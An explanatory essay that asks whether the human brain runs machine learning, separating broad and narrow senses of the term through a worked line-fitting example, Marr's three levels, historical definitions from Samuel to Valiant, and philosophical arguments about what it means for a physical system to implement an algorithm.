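# Does the human brain run machine learning? What the term does and does not commit one to

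## The question and the ideas it needs

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with systems that get better at a task through experience, without a programmer spelling out how to do it. Animals also use their brains to get better at tasks through experience, and artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, get their name and basic design from nerve cells. So people have long asked whether the brain runs machine learning, and what would follow for machines if it did. Much of the disagreement is about how brains work, but a good part of it comes from people using "machine learning" to mean different things.

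The first of two opposing arguments is that machines can learn as we do because the brain runs machine learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of it in 2025 when he accepted an honorary doctorate at the University of Toronto. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he told the audience that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital one could not do the same things. He said that AI could learn anything he or they could.

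The second argument is that machines cannot learn as we do because the brain does not use backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual way of working out how to correct a layered neural network, by passing its errors backwards through the layers. James Fodor, then a doctoral student in cognitive neuroscience, argued along these lines in TNW's *Neural networks don’t work like the human brain because they ‘learn’ differently* (2022). He wrote that the brain cannot implement backpropagation because the procedure needs external signals that do not exist in the brain. But he concluded only that many researchers think we will need new approaches before we can build machines that truly think and learn like humans.

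Someone could consistently accept both premises, though they seem to contradict each other, because the term "machine learning" can have two senses. In the broad sense, machine learning is any procedure, whatever it runs on, that uses experience to change a system's stored state so that the system performs better. In the narrow sense, it is the set of methods that engineers now use to build AI systems, chiefly training deep (many-layered) neural networks by backpropagation and gradient descent. Gradient descent changes a system's adjustable quantities in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Sutskever's argument needs only the broad sense, if it needs the term at all, while Fodor's premise concerns the narrow sense.

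Their conclusions are also closer than they look. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records that he expected another "age of research" from 2026, after about five years in which the field had mostly scaled up existing methods. So he was not relying on those methods alone either.

A difference between brains and machines also does not have to count against the machines. On an October 2023 panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that digital systems that use backpropagation are "maybe actually better than what we've got" because one can run many identical copies of them and they pack more knowledge into fewer connections. For fifty years he had thought that making AI more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer really believed it. The claim that the brain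 lacks backpropagation is also disputed. Whittington's *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reviews proposals for how nerve cells could approximate it.

### A very small learner

Most of the vocabulary comes out of one toy case, fitting a straight line to points. Suppose a system has to predict $y$ from $x$, and its whole experience consists of three points: $(1,2)$, $(2,5)$ and $(3,6)$. It predicts with the line

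$$\hat y = wx + b.$$

The slope $w$ and the intercept $b$ are its parameters, the quantities that learning changes. The designer chose a straight line before the system saw any data. This choice is an inductive bias because it limits the system to finding straight-line patterns.

To improve, the system needs a measure of how badly it is doing. That is the loss function, and a common choice adds up the squared errors:

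$$L(w,b) = \sum_i \big(y_i - (wx_i + b)\big)^2.$$

Start with $w = b = 0$. The system predicts 0 every time and its loss is $4 + 25 + 36 = 65$.

The learning rule says how each parameter changes in response to experience. Here is a simple one. Take a point, compute the error $e = y - \hat y$, and then set

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,e\,x, \qquad b \leftarrow b + 0.1\,e.$$

If the prediction was too low, both parameters increase. The slope increases more when $x$ is large, because it then contributes more to the error. The error on the first point is 2, so both parameters become 0.2. On the second point, the system predicts 0.6, which is 4.4 too low, and moves to $w = 1.08$, $b = 0.64$. On the third, it predicts 3.88, which is 2.12 too low, and ends at about $w = 1.72$, $b = 0.85$. The loss has dropped from 65 to about 0.84. It cannot reach zero because the three points do not lie on one line,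 but further passes with smaller steps bring it close to the minimum of about 0.67.

Running the rule over the data like this is training. Afterwards, the system can take $x = 4$ and return about 7.7 without changing $w$ or $b$. AI researchers call using the system this way inference. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, draws the same distinction for brains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He separates innate rules for making lasting changes to neurons or their connections from innate rules for what signals to send right now. Engineers often finish training a system before they release it, whereas a person keeps learning while acting.

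A neural network has the same parts, only more of them. Each artificial neuron takes several inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and produces an output. Quanta Magazine (2021) traces this design to the late 1950s. The weights are the parameters, and a large network can have billions of them.

The line-fitter is a case of supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. In self-supervised learning, the system gets its targets from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text and checking it against the actual word. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, a score for how well things went, but nobody tells it which action would have been best.

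Fodor relies on the first of these, writing that neural networks typically learn by supervision while most human learning is unsupervised. But his own example of a language task is a network that learns to predict the next word. Most researchers would now call that self-supervised, because the text already contains the answer and nobody has to label it. A child listening to speech also hears which word comes next. Children can also use imitation and feedback, as Fodor points out, so the two cases differ. But the presence or absence of a teacher distinguishes them less clearly than TNW's article suggests.

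### The same parts in a brain

A brain consists largely of neurons, which are cells that signal to one another, and the cells that support them. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, and its strength determines how much. A weight in an artificial network is a drastically simplified synapse, with a single number in place of the chemistry.

Plasticity is any lasting change in the nervous system caused by activity or experience. Byrnes explains that neuroscientists use the word to mean that some biochemical trigger durably changes something in the brain, in a specific way and under specific conditions. The change is often in a synapse, but it can also be in gene expression or the insulation around nerve fibres. In algorithmic terms, he says, plasticity just means that the brain has variables it can alter.

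That makes plasticity a much weaker idea than training a network. Byrnes's example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that makes the mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. He reads the circuit as little more than a counter. It might have a single adjustable quantity, and it is hard to say what scaling it up would mean. So finding that part of the brain is plastic does not show that it contains anything like a network in training.

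The classic candidate for the brain's learning rule is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. It accounted for some limited kinds of learning. Quanta Magazine reports that it did much worse for large networks that had to learn from mistakes, because neurons deep in the network received no direct signal about an error.

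The line-fitter doesn't face this difficulty. Its two parameters both act directly on the output, so the size of $x$ is enough to show how much the slope contributed to a miss. A synapse in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, sits inside a multilayered network. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backpropagation and the brain* that this makes it difficult to determine how changing one synapse affects the behaviour of the whole system. Working out which parameters were responsible for a good or bad result is called the problem of credit assignment. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks, but it is much less clear how brains do.

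The comparison is weakest for the loss function. An engineer writes one before training starts, but nobody wrote one for the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Byrnes's proposal that a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" does the equivalent job by supplying the goals and reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns. One can doubt this hypothesis about how the brain divides its work and still accept that brains learn.

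### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a distinction that helps to sort these claims. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book on vision, he argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because the conditions we expect a bill to meet together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or how they are split into piles, and returning an item should cancel its price.

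The middle level concerns how to do the addition. The designer picks a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The two choices depend on each other, since carrying digits works well with Arabic numerals and badly with Roman ones.

The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, with a nervous system and a pencil in place of transistors.

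The line-fitter can be described at the same three levels. At the top, it finds the line with the smallest squared error. In the middle, it adjusts two numbers after each point. A statistician would instead solve for the best line in one step, which gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1/3. That is a different algorithm for the same task. At the bottom level, either algorithm could run on a laptop or be worked out by hand in a notebook. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a parallel example from modern AI, a reinforcement learning system. Its top level is the objective of getting as much reward as possible over time, its middle level is the network's architecture and learning procedure, and its bottom level is the software and the chips.

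Now take the sentence "the brain does machine learning". At the top level it can mean that the brain uses experience to get better at things, which is the broad sense and which hardly anyone denies. At the middle level it can mean that the brain follows the procedures that engineers use, and here there is plenty to deny. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh took up a claim of this kind, namely that learning changes neural activity in the mathematically prescribed way that optimisation (the systematic reduction of a loss) would predict. Carnegie Mellon University's *Does the Brain Learn in the Same Way That Machines Learn?* (2021) lists three things that they could not readily explain on that view:

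- the variability of neural activity stays inflexible throughout learning;
- several learning processes are at work even in simple tasks;
- large changes in activity occur that have nothing specific to do with the task.

None of this is evidence against the top-level claim. Nobody thinks the two are alike at the bottom level. Marr noted that a brain has about ten thousand connections for every nerve cell, while a conventional computer has similar numbers of connections and logic gates.

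The levels also show where Fodor's argument needs more support. It starts at the bottom (the brain lacks certain signals), moves to the middle (so it does not run backpropagation), and ends at the top (so systems that do run it will not learn as humans do). The first step is reasonable in form. Near the end of *Vision* (1982), Marr asked whether the levels are independent and answered "Not really", because the hardware affects which algorithms are practical. The second step is harder to justify, since two algorithms can do the same job, as the two ways of fitting the line do. It requires a reason to think that backpropagation in particular falls short. One of Fodor's reasons is that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 400 billion words, which would take a person thousands of years to read.

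Sutskever's argument also has a gap. He infers what one kind of hardware could achieve from what another kind achieves, but Marr warned that some styles of algorithm suit some physical substrates better than others. Some philosophers of science go further and object to treating Marr's levels as separate at all, preferring a single integrated account of the mechanism.

The answer matters to AI forecasters and safety researchers. Forecasters have used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level learning takes. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive includes a "lifetime anchor". *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains the calculation, in which $10^{15}$ operations per second over about 30 years, or $10^9$ seconds, comes to $10^{24}$ operations. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, and the figure is informative only if growing up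 resembles training in the relevant way. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes treats artificial general intelligence built on the brain's learning principles as a distinct and unsolved safety problem that depends largely on the design of the reward function. If brains and current AI systems learn in importantly different ways, safety methods that work on current systems may not work on brain-like ones.

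## What counts as machine learning

People who argue about whether brains do machine learning rarely say whose definition they are using, and the answer depends on the definition. Several definitions mention a computer. One requires success on cases the learner has never met, while another includes programs that only remember what they have seen. The broad sense, which counts any improvement that a system stores from experience, is close to some of these definitions and much looser than others.

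### Samuel's checkers player

Historians usually credit the term "machine learning" to Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described two ways of getting an IBM 704 computer to learn checkers. He gave no formal definition of the term, but he wanted the computer to behave in a way that we would call learning if we saw it in a person or an animal.

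Arthur Samuel is now credited with defining machine learning as the "field of study that gives computers the ability to learn without ...". An annotated online copy of his 1959 paper prints this definition in quotation marks as his, but according to a biographical page, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, it does not appear verbatim in the paper and is a paraphrase that everyone cites. John Koza, who developed a way of evolving computer programs, used similar words in a tutorial and marked them only as "attributed to" Samuel. Samuel himself wrote, more modestly, that programmers had to spell out every method in exact detail, and that learning from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort".

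Samuel's "much of" is important because he programmed the learning itself explicitly. By his own count, the program had about 1,100 instructions for basic play, 1,500 for one learning method and 650 for the other. He didn't program the judgement of positions that the learning produced.

The simpler method was rote learning. The program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead, scoring the positions it could reach, and working backwards, assuming the opponent would always make the best reply. With rote learning, it also saved the positions it met in play and their scores. If a saved position turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already rested on a search of three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions saved, it opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated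 it a better-than-average novice. He counted rote learning as learning, though perhaps the most elementary type worth discussing.

His other method was generalisation, in which the program kept lessons instead of positions. It scored a position with a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_i c_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ measures some feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each $c_i$ is an adjustable weight. It used 16 features at a time out of a list of 38. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, it had probably undervalued the earlier position, and the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. For each feature, the program kept a running average of how often the feature had pointed the right way, and it set the weights from these averages.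 The biographical page notes that Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, later identified this as the first temporal-difference learning, which means learning from the gap between successive predictions.

The program had 16 weights, and in its first 28 games it learned fast but erratically. Amateurs who played it partway through called it "tricky but beatable". One defect was an instance of the credit assignment problem. The program credited positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the earlier positions that had set them up.

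Samuel fixed the value of being ahead in pieces by hand, as one of the instructions that defined the task, and the program could not change it. If he had reversed its sign, he wrote, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers better and better, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. He added in a footnote that without this fixed term the program could have made its predictions agree by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. So Samuel's kind of learning requires a standard that the learner can't change. It does not require statistics in any deep sense or, since rote learning counts, generalisation.

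Samuel put the idea more abstractly in a 1962 essay, which *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) quotes. He argued that a machine would learn from its experience if it had an automatic way to test "the effectiveness of any current weight assignment in terms of actual performance" and a mechanism for altering the weights to maximise that performance. Apart from the word "machine", nothing in this description rules out a brain.

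### Task, performance and experience

Most courses teach a definition from a 1997 textbook by Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. As reproduced in Riddle's (1998) lecture notes, it begins "A computer program is said to learn from experience E". The program learns with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For Samuel's program, T is playing checkers, P could be the share of games won, and E is the games it has played. The line-fitter also meets the definition, with its loss as P (lower is better).

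Under this definition, learning is relative to a performance measure, P, which everyday talk usually leaves unstated. A player who practises only against weak opponents may get better at beating them while picking up habits that lose to strong ones, so whether he has learned depends on which opponents P covers. The definition also puts no limit on what P can be. If P is how well a hinge stays shut, a hinge that rusts in the rain could count as learning. The definition is therefore useful only when P matters for some independent reason.

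A brain improves at tasks with experience. Only the words "computer program" exclude it from Mitchell's definition, and he did not always use them. On the slides for the same textbook, Mitchell (1997) defined learning as "improving with experience at some task" and listed psychology and neurobiology among the relevant disciplines. According to *The Discipline of Machine Learning 笔记* (2016), a set of reading notes on his 2006 paper, he later wrote about a "system" that "reliably improves" its performance. He described the field's central question as partly about the laws that govern "all learning processes". A brain fits this broader definition.

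Two other AI pioneers defined learning without mentioning computers. In 1983, Herbert Simon, who was also an economist, defined it as a change in a system that lets it do the same task, or tasks from the same population, more effectively next time (quoted in Maclin's course slides, *Machine Learning*). In 1985, Marvin Minsky defined it as "useful changes in our minds." Minsky's definition easily fits people, but it fits Samuel's program only if one grants that the program has a mind.

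### Success on new cases

None of this requires the learner to cope with anything new. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, added that requirement to the theory. He opened *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) by observing that humans seem to acquire concepts without anyone programming them, and defined learning as acquiring knowledge in the absence of explicit programming. The slogan credited to Samuel is much closer to Valiant's wording than to Samuel's own.

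In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in the form researchers now use, the learner sees random examples from some source, each labelled as an instance of a concept or not, and then picks a rule. A class of concepts is learnable if some procedure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, picks a rule with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on fresh examples from the same source. The procedure must work for every concept in the class and every source of examples. The number of examples and computing steps it needs must also stay manageable as the problem grows and as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink.

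A short calculation shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is right, and keeps any rule that fits all $m$ examples. A bad rule, with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, gets through all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one bad rule gets through is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is below $\delta$ if

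$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, 169 examples are enough.

A learner that considers every possible rule on 20 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{20}$ possible combinations of inputs, about a million, and $2^{2^{20}}$ possible rules. The formula gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of different combinations, so the guarantee is useless. A learner gets a useful guarantee only by ruling out most rules in advance. This is an inductive bias, so Valiant's kind of learner is very different from a mind that starts with no leanings.

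His definition requires steps of computation, limited resources and success on new cases, but it does not require the learner to be man-made. In *Evolvability* (2009) he treated Darwinian evolution as a restricted form of the same kind of learning, because evolution responds only to how well a whole organism does on average and never to individual examples. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013) he coined the word "ecorithm" for an algorithm that gets its knowledge by interacting with an environment, and he argued that evolution and individual brains both run ecorithms. That claim is about what kind of process they are, and nobody has proved that a brain achieves $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for any stated class of concepts. Even with such a proof, the guarantee would lapse if the world changed and new examples stopped resembling the old ones.

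### Textbooks, standards and laws

Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012) defines machine learning more statistically, as methods that automatically detect patterns in data and use them to predict future data or make decisions under uncertainty. Brains detect patterns and use them to make predictions, so whether they meet this definition depends only on whether "methods" must be something people devised. Ten years later, Murphy opened the successor volume with Mitchell's definition instead.

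ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard vocabulary for AI, defines machine learning more narrowly, as a "process of optimizing model parameters through computational techniques" so that the model's behaviour reflects data or experience. Whether a brain qualifies then depends on whether its synaptic changes are computational and whether they optimise anything, both of which are open to dispute. The definition also fits some ordinary machine learning badly. The nearest-neighbour method stores every example it sees and gives each new case the answer of the most similar stored one, so it need not optimise any parameters.

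The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines machine learning as an application of artificial intelligence that enables systems to learn and improve automatically from data or experience, "without being explicitly programmed". It defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that works towards "human-defined objectives". A brain meets neither condition, since it is not machine-based in the intended sense and nobody defined its objectives.

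Philosophers sometimes make the same distinction explicitly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* discusses the thesis that intelligence can be "made, not grown", and "for brevity's sake" it uses "machine" only for artificial machines. That convention is sensible in an article about AI, but it excludes brains by definition, so it is not evidence about how brains learn.

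### Learning in psychology and biology

Psychologists began with learning in organisms. Gregory Kimble's classic 1961 definition of learning is a relatively permanent change in what an organism is disposed to do, as a result of reinforced practice. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines it as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. Such definitions exclude changes caused by fatigue, injury or growing up.

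Unlike Mitchell and Simon, these psychologists did not require improvement. A child who fears every dog after one bite has learned something, and so has a gambler who develops a ruinous habit. Under Mitchell's definition, each has learned only with respect to a measure on which they now do better, such as how well the child avoids dogs. The broad sense follows Mitchell in requiring improvement, so it leaves out some of what psychologists study.

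Biologists often apply the word "learning" to very simple changes. Repeatedly touching the siphon of the sea slug *Aplysia* weakens the reflex that pulls in its gill. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced this habituation largely to weaker transmission at the synapses between sensory and motor neurons, and neuroscientists treat habituation as a basic form of learning. Hardly anyone in AI would be impressed by a system that learned only to ignore a repeated touch. So "learning" can mean much less in a biology paper than in an AI paper, even though the broad sense covers both.

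### Hard cases

The table shows how four of these conditions classify some awkward cases. The Mitchell column uses his 1997 wording literally, and the column on new cases uses an informal version of Valiant's requirement.

| Case | Broad sense | Mitchell, 1997 wording | Copes with new cases | De Houwer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchbox machine for noughts and crosses | Yes | Only if matchboxes can run a program | No, each box covers one position | No, not an organism |
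| Flash drive | Barely, at returning what it stored | No, not a program | No | No, not an organism |
| Mouse circuit that counts fights won | Yes, with perhaps one variable | No, not a program | Yes, new opponents | Yes |
| Natural selection | Yes, for the population | No, not a program | Yes, within limits | No, it works across generations |
| Language model that picks up a task from its prompt | Yes for model plus prompt, no for the weights | Yes | Yes | No, not an organism |
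| Cultured neurons trained on Pong | Yes, if the improvement lasts | No, not a program | Not shown | Doubtful |
| Brain simulated on a computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Living brain | Yes | No, not a program | Yes | Yes |

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, built the matchbox machine in the early 1960s. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the opening player could face, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. Each box held coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. The operator found the right box, drew a bead at random and made that move. After a win, the operator returned each bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned it with one more, and after a loss, removed it for good. So if a box held four beads for each of three moves, a win would raise the chance of repeating the move from 4/12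 (33%) to 7/15 (47%), and a loss would lower it to 3/11 (27%). Over a few hundred games, the machine became a competent player.

Michie's machine contains no electronics, and a person has to operate it by hand. But the person follows fixed rules and needs no skill at the game, and the machine's play improves through changes in the bead counts. Most people would call the same rules machine learning if they ran on a laptop, which is a good reason not to read "computer program" too strictly.

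Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* counts a blank flash drive as something that learns from scratch, because one can get nothing useful out of it until one has written something in. Some established machine learning methods add little to such a store. Samuel's rote learner stored positions and added a search that used them, while the nearest-neighbour method stores examples and adds a rule for judging similarity. The drive alone has no rule for applying its contents to a case that isn't already there. Adding generalisation to the definition would exclude the drive, but it would also exclude Michie's machine, because what one box learns never helps another.

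In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, with no change to its weights. Mitchell's definition counts this as machine learning because performance improves with the examples. The standards bodies' wording does not, because the process optimises no parameters while the model reads. Under the broad sense, the answer depends on what counts as the system. The weights alone stay the same, but the model together with the text it has read stores something new until the text is removed. Kimble's "relatively permanent" would be hard to apply, because one conversation can keep the lesson for days while another with the same weights starts afresh.

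The Pong study is *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), by Brett Kagan and colleagues. They grew human and mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, which signalled the ball's position to the cells and read their activity to move the paddle. The cells received a predictable burst of stimulation after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. The researchers reported longer rallies within five minutes of play, and no comparable gain in cultures without this feedback.

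Fuat Balcı and colleagues replied in 2023 that the results did not justify words like "sentience" and "intelligence". They have a good point, but one can reject both words and still accept that the cultures learned. Whether the broad sense applies depends mainly on whether the feedback caused the improvement and whether the cells stored it. A gain within minutes is weak evidence of storage, since stimulation can temporarily alter how neurons fire without causing a lasting change.

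The simulated brain is the most useful case for the main question. In this thought experiment, a computer reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail that its simulated synapses change as the real ones would, and over a year it learns Portuguese as she would have. The simulation is a computer program that improves at a task with experience, so it satisfies Mitchell's 1997 wording. It is also an artefact, so it meets the requirement of being made, not grown. Yet by assumption every change in it matches a change in her. If the simulation does machine learning and she does not, the difference lies only in what the process runs on and where it came from, not in the learning procedure. Someone who doubts that a simulation can really learn will reject the example, but they need a reason beyond the definition.

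### One variable or many

The circuit that counts a mouse's fights is the weakest example from the brain that still fits the broad sense of machine learning. Byrnes calls such things "idiosyncratic mutable variables" and separates them from learning algorithms. His other examples include a circuit in the rat hypothalamus that raises the animal's baseline appetite for salt if the animal repeatedly runs dangerously low on it. Another circuit, in the brainstem, keeps maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned so that an animal looks straight at a flash or a noise. It can correct itself when the animal wears prism glasses, and Byrnes guesses that it may need only about eight adjustable quantities to do so.

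He offers two ways to tell them apart. One is the number of parameters, which may run to millions in a learning algorithm. The other is whether the thing would work better if scaled up, which the mouse's counter would not. The scaling test is better. Counting parameters would group the line-fitter, which has just two, with the mouse's counter. But with more inputs and weights and the same sort of rule, the line-fitter will learn patterns that no straight line can capture.

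If the circuit is a pure counter, it is in the same state in any two mice with ten wins each, even if one beat ten small rivals in its own nest and the other beat ten large ones elsewhere. Neither mouse can learn from further fights which opponents to avoid. A counter that runs from 0 to 100 holds less than seven bits of information about the animal's life. A system with many parameters can record different histories differently, so later behaviour can depend on those differences.

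Byrnes thinks there is a grey area in principle, but in practice he finds that each example of plasticity falls clearly on one side. He also warns that we can't classify an example by its chemistry, since the same synaptic mechanism could serve a learning algorithm in one part of the brain and a single variable in another.

### What the broad sense leaves open

Many people hear "the brain does machine learning" and picture a large artificial neural network in a data centre. The broad sense does not commit anyone to that picture, and Samuel's program is enough to show it:

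- **Neural networks.** Samuel considered using a randomly connected net that learned by reward and punishment. He set it aside as much less efficient, and too far from practical at the size machines then allowed.
- **Gradients.** He did describe learning as a search for the highest point in a space of possible scoring rules. But the program set its weights from running averages and never computed a gradient.
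- **Labelled data.** The generalising program learned largely by playing against another version of itself. Samuel did use book games by masters to test it, but he resisted giving it their knowledge of how to play.
- **A separate training phase.** The version that learned adjusted its weights after each move, including in games against people.
- **A blank slate.** The program started with the rules of checkers, a list of 38 features and a fixed preference for having more pieces.

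Byrnes thinks that most of the human brain learns from scratch, but he distinguishes this from the claim that the brain starts as a blank slate. Genes could still determine the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and how fast each region learns. He says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his idea, though he doesn't believe there are that many.

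He also imagines a bird that is born able to tell whether a song is good but not to sing one, and that learns to sing by trial and error. Its song would be learned, yet we would rightly call it innate, and the bird would not have copied it from anything in its surroundings.

### Whether the term is too broad

One can fairly object that a term covering matchboxes, mice and evolution is no longer informative. Read literally, the broad sense even counts a weightlifter's muscles as learning, because they change with use and perform better afterwards. The natural fix is to require that "experience" supply information, so that what the system stores lets it respond differently to different situations. Stronger muscles do the same thing with more force, so they don't qualify. The mouse's counter only just qualifies, since it stores one fact about the past, which the mouse uses to decide how to treat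 a rival.

With that repair, the broad sense still excludes many things. A foal that stands within hours of birth is mostly using abilities it did not have to practise. Before Samuel added any learning to his program, it already played what he called a fairly interesting game, purely by looking ahead. A faster computer or a programmer correcting its weights by hand would also have improved its play, but in neither case would the program have learned from experience. A thermostat responds to the temperature but keeps no record of it.

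The objection is right that the claim about brains commits one to little. It doesn't specify how many examples a brain needs, how a brain changes its synapses, or how much was built in before learning began. But the claim could have been false, because human abilities might all have developed on a genetic timetable, as teeth do. Reading shows that they don't. People invented writing only about five thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have built reading into the brain, and those who never practise reading never acquire it.

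## What it means for a brain to run an algorithm

The broad sense of machine learning does not specify how a brain improves. Many researchers make the more specific claim that the brain runs a particular learning algorithm. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) quotes a textbook definition of an algorithm as "a sequence of computational steps that transform the input into the output". The claim that a brain runs an algorithm is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. An algorithm *describes* a system if it gives correct answers about what the system does. It *simulates* the system if it also reproduces the stages the system goes through. The system runs, or *carries out*, the algorithm only if the algorithm's steps occur in the system and produce the result.

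A planet's orbit separates them. To find where Mercury will be at a time $t$ after its closest approach to the Sun, an astronomer can solve Kepler's equation,

$$E - e\sin E = \frac{2\pi t}{T},$$

where $T$ is the length of Mercury's year, $e$ (about 0.2056) measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, and $E$ is an angle that fixes the planet's position. No simple formula gives $E$, so the astronomer guesses and corrects. A quarter of the way through the year, the right-hand side is 1.571. Starting from that as a guess and repeatedly computing $1.571 + e\sin E$ gives 1.776, then 1.772, then 1.772 again. This algorithm describes the orbit correctly, but Mercury doesn't overshoot to 1.776 and come back.

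A simulation instead starts with Mercury's position and velocity, computes the Sun's pull, moves the planet a little and repeats. Mercury's 88-day year takes about 2,100 steps if each step is an hour, and about 127,000 if each is a minute. Both programs follow the planet closely, but the question of how many steps Mercury itself takes has no sensible answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) warns against this confusion. We can model rivers and planetary systems on computers, but that does not mean they compute. Brette makes the same point about nerve cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations relate the voltage across a neuron's membrane to other physical quantities. A computer solves them in small numerical steps, but the membrane does not take those steps. Some physicists think the universe is fundamentally a giant computation, for instance a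 grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, though the encyclopedia finds little positive evidence for this. Even if these physicists are right, Mercury would be carrying out the grid's rule, not the astronomer's guesses.

Not every physical system is like a planet, though. Brette's earlier essay *What is computational neuroscience?* compares a set of dominoes with a tent. The dominoes' response to a push could be likened to an algorithm, while the tent's response is just as lawful but has no steps. The question is whether the brain's learning is more like the dominoes or the tent, and a model that fits someone's test scores does not answer it.

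### The argument that a rock runs every program

One natural definition says that a system carries out an algorithm when its physical states line up with the algorithm's steps. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, if so, nearly everything carries out nearly everything. His argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. It goes roughly like this:

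1. A physical system runs an automaton if one can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the changes in one mirror the changes in the other.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it.
3. Any set of physical states, however unlike one another, may count together as a single state.
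4. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. By premise 2, the rock's states in each of the seven minutes differ from those in every other minute. By premise 3, we may call its states in the odd-numbered minutes A and its states in the even-numbered minutes B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.
5. The same recipe works for any ordinary object and any automaton without inputs. So every ordinary object runs every such automaton.

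The same recipe works for learning. The line-fitter went through four pairs of slope and intercept, from (0, 0) to (1.72, 0.85). If we match those pairs to the rock's states in four successive minutes, then by this definition the rock has learned to fit a line.

The philosopher John Searle argued less formally for a similar conclusion. In his view, nothing in physics makes a state computational, and an observer has to interpret it that way. He argued that a wall has so much going on inside it that, under some interpretation, it is running WordStar, an early word processor. If Putnam or Searle is right, "the brain runs backpropagation" may well be true, but we learn nothing about the brain from it, because the same would be true of any other algorithm and any other lump of matter.

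For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with that behaviour. A rock does not qualify, because it gives the wrong outputs. This claim is the more worrying one for the study of learning, because it would mean that two learners with the same behaviour always run the same algorithms, whatever goes on inside them.

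### What the rock would have done

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts premise 2 and does not rest his case on premise 3. He thinks premise 1 is too weak because it requires only that the states line up on the occasion in question, whereas a real implementation must be reliable. If the system were in a given state, however it got there, it would have to move to the right next state, even for rows of the automaton's table that never came up.

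If the line-fitter's second point had been $(2,9)$ instead of $(2,5)$, its error would have been 8.4, and it would have moved to a slope of 1.88 and an intercept of 1.04. The rock would have behaved the same way with either point. It therefore matches a record of one run but doesn't follow the line-fitter's rule, which also covers runs that never happened.

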